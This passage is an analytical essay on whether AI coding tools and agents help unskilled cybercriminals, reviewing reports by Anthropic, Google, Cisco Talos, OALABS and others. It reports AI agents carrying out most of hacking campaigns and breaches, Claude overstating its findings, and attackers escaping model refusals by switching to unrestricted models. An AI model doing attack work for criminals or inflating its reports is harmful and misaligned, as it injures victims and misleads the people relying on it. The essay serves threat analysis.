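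*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reached a similar result using a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Low-skill actors found little use for AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. People who could already program used AI more, mostly for routine development and catching errors.

This limit has a different cause from the one Hutchins ran into. A beginner who can download a script that somebody else has tested gains little from a new one that he must test himself. The study also found that newcomers valued forums as much for company and status, which a chatbot can't easily replace, as for knowledge. Forum posts may not show the whole change, though, because a beginner who gets his answers from a model has less reason to ask strangers for help. The people AI helps most could therefore be the ones who post least.

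Skilled attackers had to check the model's work too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored espionage group had used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of a hacking campaign, with perhaps four to six critical human decisions in each operation. Only a few of the dozens of attempts succeeded. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overstated its findings. When an agent reports finding a valuable password, a professional knows to try it before relying on it. A novice might do the same if trying it is easy, but would find it harder to judge a claim that a system was important or that nobody had noticed the intrusion.

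In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first use in active operations of malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. Its use doesn't show that it worked well, or better than ordinary malware. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from "nascent" to industrial-scale use of AI by attackers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker with a working attack that Google believed AI had helped to develop against a previously unknown flaw. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. These later findings make the 2025 evidence look dated, but they concern attackers in general, so they don't settle what beginners can do.

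### What attackers' own logs contain

The best evidence that checking generated code burdens real attackers comes from Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos. Its researchers collected prompts, code and other files that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that AI was a boon for sophisticated hackers, while novices struggled to get beyond making attack tools. Four of the cases show where less skilled people got stuck.

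| Aim | Skill, as Talos judged it | How far it got | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 televisions | Devices failed to connect, and the model began to refuse |
| Send bulk email to old addresses | Good with email, weak at programming | A working but unreliable mailing system | Providers couldn't authenticate the mail, and the statistics were wrong |
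| Steal login details | Novice to intermediate programmer, intermediate at running attacks | Data from 54 systems | Some features didn't work, and the tool mislabelled flaws |
| Test the security of Brazilian websites | Junior to intermediate tester, weaker at programming | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack | No successful login |

The bulk mailer knew his business well enough to doubt the system when it reported that it had delivered all 2,050 messages it sent. In the cost model's terms, he had a fair chance of noticing a fault but couldn't repair one himself. He told the AI model to find the problem, and it spent a substantial share of the recorded sessions fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. The authentication failure lasted throughout the period covered by the logs, and Gmail eventually began to limit his mail.

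In Anthropic's data on ordinary coding sessions, understanding the task mattered more than being a programmer. The bulk mailer's case shows how much someone who understands the task can do without being able to debug.

For the man with the televisions, faults in the code and the model's safeguards compounded each other. Whenever something broke, he had to go back to the model, and each time it could refuse. The model had already written the basic tool before it started refusing, so an expert could have finished it alone. The protection also depends on which model an attacker uses. When a model refused another attacker in the collection, he switched to one without restrictions, which did the work.

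The thief who stole login details didn't need good code. Only 54 of the 9,180 machines on his list, about 0.6%, yielded data, but he had automated the search and could ignore the rest. The cost model predicted that this kind of crude attack on many targets would suit an attacker with unreliable tools. The thief wasn't a complete beginner, though, since he could already run a large operation.

Some agents needed very little from their users. One Chinese-speaking operator mostly supplied goals and occasional hints while his agent took more than 4,200 actions against live services. The agent found a way to watch recordings from other people's surveillance cameras without an account. Anyone can tell whether a video plays, so he didn't need expertise to check the result. When he later asked for control of a server, the agent tried several times and recorded that it had failed.

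Cisco Talos concludes that skill largely determines how much attackers can do with AI. The novices it studied made tools that technically worked but had few functions, and could do little to improve them. This is good evidence that checking generated code is a burden and that it hampers people who can't program. It is weaker evidence that experts gained more from AI, because the logs don't show what each person would have achieved without it.

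### Beginners who broke in

Other attackers with little apparent skill did complete intrusions. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (June 2026) described more than 1,000 agent sessions recovered by OALABS, a group of security researchers. The attacker gave vague instructions, and the agent worked out which systems were exposed, wrote the code, tested the access and collected the data. It also wrote a report on each success, estimating what the stolen data was worth. According to the researchers, the agent supplied most of the technical skill the attacker seemed to lack.

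This is the strongest single case against the claim that the need to check generated code cancels out what novices gain from AI. He breached at least 14 companies and appears to have checked very little himself. The article doesn't list how many companies he tried to breach, so his success rate is unknown, but even a low rate would do little to weaken this case because he still had at least 14 victims.

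The logs contain no sign that he made any money, so if that was his goal, he may not have completed the whole chain. Bad code may have had nothing to do with that. The models raised most of their few objections at the stage of turning stolen data into cash, which also takes buyers, accounts and some knowledge of how criminals do business.

His own mistakes were ones that nothing would prompt an agent to catch. He ran his agents on someone else's server, and the owner found them and passed the files to the researchers. He had also asked Claude to help with his CV, which contained his full name and employment details such as his LinkedIn profile. This caused no crash, and he probably had no idea that it mattered.

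*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) summarises a study by the consultancy NorForge of criminals who used a free, open-source agent program and forgot to protect their control panels. Some of their instructions were just a few words naming what they wanted to steal. About 90% of the attempts failed. The average cost was $4.17 per target and about $50 per successful break-in, which implies roughly one success for every 12 targets.

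Sanabria calls this inefficient and relatively expensive, and a skilled hacker would probably have spent less. But a beginner may not be able to break in at all without the agent, and $50 is little to pay for a stolen credit card database. The criminals could pay for a twelfth attempt without finding out why the first 11 had failed. As in the cost model, when failed attempts are cheap, an attacker who doesn't care which target he gets can keep trying instead of checking carefully.

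The victims had basic weaknesses that are relatively simple to prevent, so the prediction about easy targets holds. But there are a great many easy targets. In 2016, two criminals paid a programmer for a script that found more than 100,000 working logins. They used one to break into Uber and had time to use only one other before their arrest. They lacked people to carry out more attacks, and agents can do that work.

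Anthropic has the largest collection of cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had used Claude Code. The share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score and accounted for about 8% of the variation. The least skilled actors used about 16 attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20 (Anthropic, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

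The analysis records what people used the model for, which is closer to a count of raw output than to a measure of success. So although AI seems to have nearly erased the difference between novices and experts, a beginner who asks for help with 16 techniques may have made none of them work. The risk score adds together the threat from the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. An account can therefore score highly for working malware that nobody used, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

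The kinds of help people sought are more informative. About two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Moving between machines depends on an environment the attacker can't fully see, where a novice would find checking hardest, and this may explain the low share. Alternatively, most of these users may never have got into a network at all. Guru and colleagues also report that more low- and mid-skill actors were using Claude for live operations in the second half of the year, as we would expect if the limit were weakening.

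In August 2025 Anthropic described a ransomware seller who depended on Claude for the core components of his product. He could evidently sell something he couldn't have built, so he clearly gained from using it. But buyers can pay before anyone finds out how good the product is, so the case is better evidence of what novices can sell than of what they can break into.

### Few resources, plenty of skill

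Reports often group beginners with small but capable criminal teams. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* covers a warning from September 2026. Its main example is the group TeamPCP, which used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the agents did the troubleshooting without an operator, so they had taken over much of the debugging, as agents did in the security tests.

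TeamPCP was skilled, though it lacked a state's resources. It had written its own malware and been compromising widely used sources of software since March. Its members probably knew what good instructions for an agent looked like and could judge the results. The case shows that experts can now skip much of the checking, but a beginner with the same chatbot might write much worse instructions.

Two more cases involve skilled attackers. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes experienced criminals who used agents to eliminate slow manual steps. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent chose targets, found tools and started attacks by itself. However, the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. A novice would have had only the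 agent's attacks and might have achieved nothing.

### Which attacks come to light

Nobody has a random sample of attackers. The evidence from Talos, OALABS and NorForge exists only because attackers exposed their own files, so it could exaggerate both the share of attackers who are beginners and the trouble beginners have with bad code. Suppose that 1,000 beginners and 1,000 experts use AI, and that one beginner in ten exposes their files but only one expert in a hundred does. Researchers would find the files of 100 beginners and 10 experts. Those beginners would also be the careless ones, who probably checked their code less than other beginners did.

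Reports from victims have the opposite problem, because most failed attempts never reach a victim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 beginners try to build an attack. Of these, 900 give up before they reach a victim, 80 attack and fail, and 20 break in. If 15 of the break-ins and 4 of the failed attacks become public, beginners will appear to succeed 79% of the time. The actual success rate is 20% among those who attacked and 2% among all who started. The verification burden most affected the 900 who gave up, and they left almost no evidence.

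Judging skill from traces is also risky. An agent can write tidy, professional code for someone who doesn't understand it, and a busy expert may type instructions as vague as a beginner's. Hutchins once used the emojis in a state-backed group's code to work out which model the group had used, so signs of AI don't mean the attacker was an amateur. AI found on an attacker's server also may not have helped with the attack. One man in the Talos collection hijacked hundreds of computers to generate cryptocurrency and received payments for it. He used AI constantly for other work, but the recovered conversations don't connect it to the hijacking.

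Companies that publish these reports usually sell protection, so they benefit when readers are alarmed. ThreatDown (2026) describes an attacker who had no knowledge of industrial systems until AI supplied it. The breach failed, but the company writes that "the implication is what matters" and then mentions water supplies, power grids and hospitals. The failure matters at least as much here, because it may show the difference between being told about a system and being able to attack it.

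Unit 42 says that criminal chatbots such as WormGPT 4 give novices abilities that only knowledgeable attackers used to have. Its researchers asked the chatbots for malicious scripts and messages, but didn't report giving the scripts to novices, so their tests show what the chatbots produce but not whether it helps novices carry out attacks. The article also advertises the company's own AI security service. Hutchins, by contrast, told Scholes that using WormGPT was like painting a house with a toothbrush. He may have tried a different version, since several products use the name.

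Reassurance can also be good for business. The interview with Hutchins appeared on the website of Expel, which sells network monitoring, and the interview's message is that companies with sound defences can manage the threat. His complaint about exaggeration is fair, though. One research paper classed WannaCry as an AI-powered attack, although the outbreak came more than five years before ChatGPT, and the paper circulated widely before its publisher withdrew it.

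### More attacks, but by whom?

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) summarises its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC linked the rise to freely available programs that let agents carry out attacks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These programs let attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost, but they exploited no new weaknesses. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect.

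Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true. Attackers may have been using old weaknesses more without yet exploiting many of the new ones, and some victims may have reported incidents late.

Even an accurate count of attacks wouldn't show who had become more capable. In the invented figures below, the monthly number of break-ins doubles in three different ways.

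| | Break-ins by experts | Break-ins by beginners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 people × 8 = 800 | 1,000 people × 0.2 = 200 | 1,000 |
| Experts work faster | 100 × 18 = 1,800 | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 | 2,000 |
| Each beginner succeeds more often | 100 × 8 = 800 | 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 | 2,000 |
| More beginners take part | 100 × 8 = 800 | 6,000 × 0.2 = 1,200 | 2,000 |

In the first of these, low-skill attackers have gained nothing. In the last, beginners are no better than before, but there are six times as many of them. AI could have caused that increase by persuading more people that they could carry out an attack. The increase might also have happened because criminal services became easier to buy. Norway's national criminal investigation service (NCIS) says that commercial services and the division of labour are lowering the threshold for serious cybercrime. A beginner who rents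 a tested tool doesn't have to write or check any code, with or without AI.

The NCSC's findings don't show which of these happened. The NCSC says in its post that the attack programs give a "typical" attacker no capability he couldn't already get. That is consistent with a large gain for people below the typical level, and also with no gain except speed. The best-known of the programs was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. An expert and a novice who run the same program may leave very similar traces.

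These programs also change who does the checking. ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors criminal forums, finds that building an effective AI attack tool is expensive, difficult and still unreliable, which helps explain why criminals mostly trade in access to existing models. But once somebody capable has built and tested such a program and given it away, thousands of others can benefit from that work. The Cambridge paper *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes the same advantage in ready-made scripts, but an agent can also adapt to a target its author never saw. The user still has to deal with faults that appear only on that target, and with noise he may not know he is making.

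Investigators could learn more from existing cases by recording what each identified attacker had achieved before using AI, how many targets they tried, where failed attempts stopped, and whether they fixed any problems or moved on to other targets. A rise in break-ins by people with no earlier record would be better evidence that AI helps beginners than any total count of break-ins, unless police had just become better at catching them.
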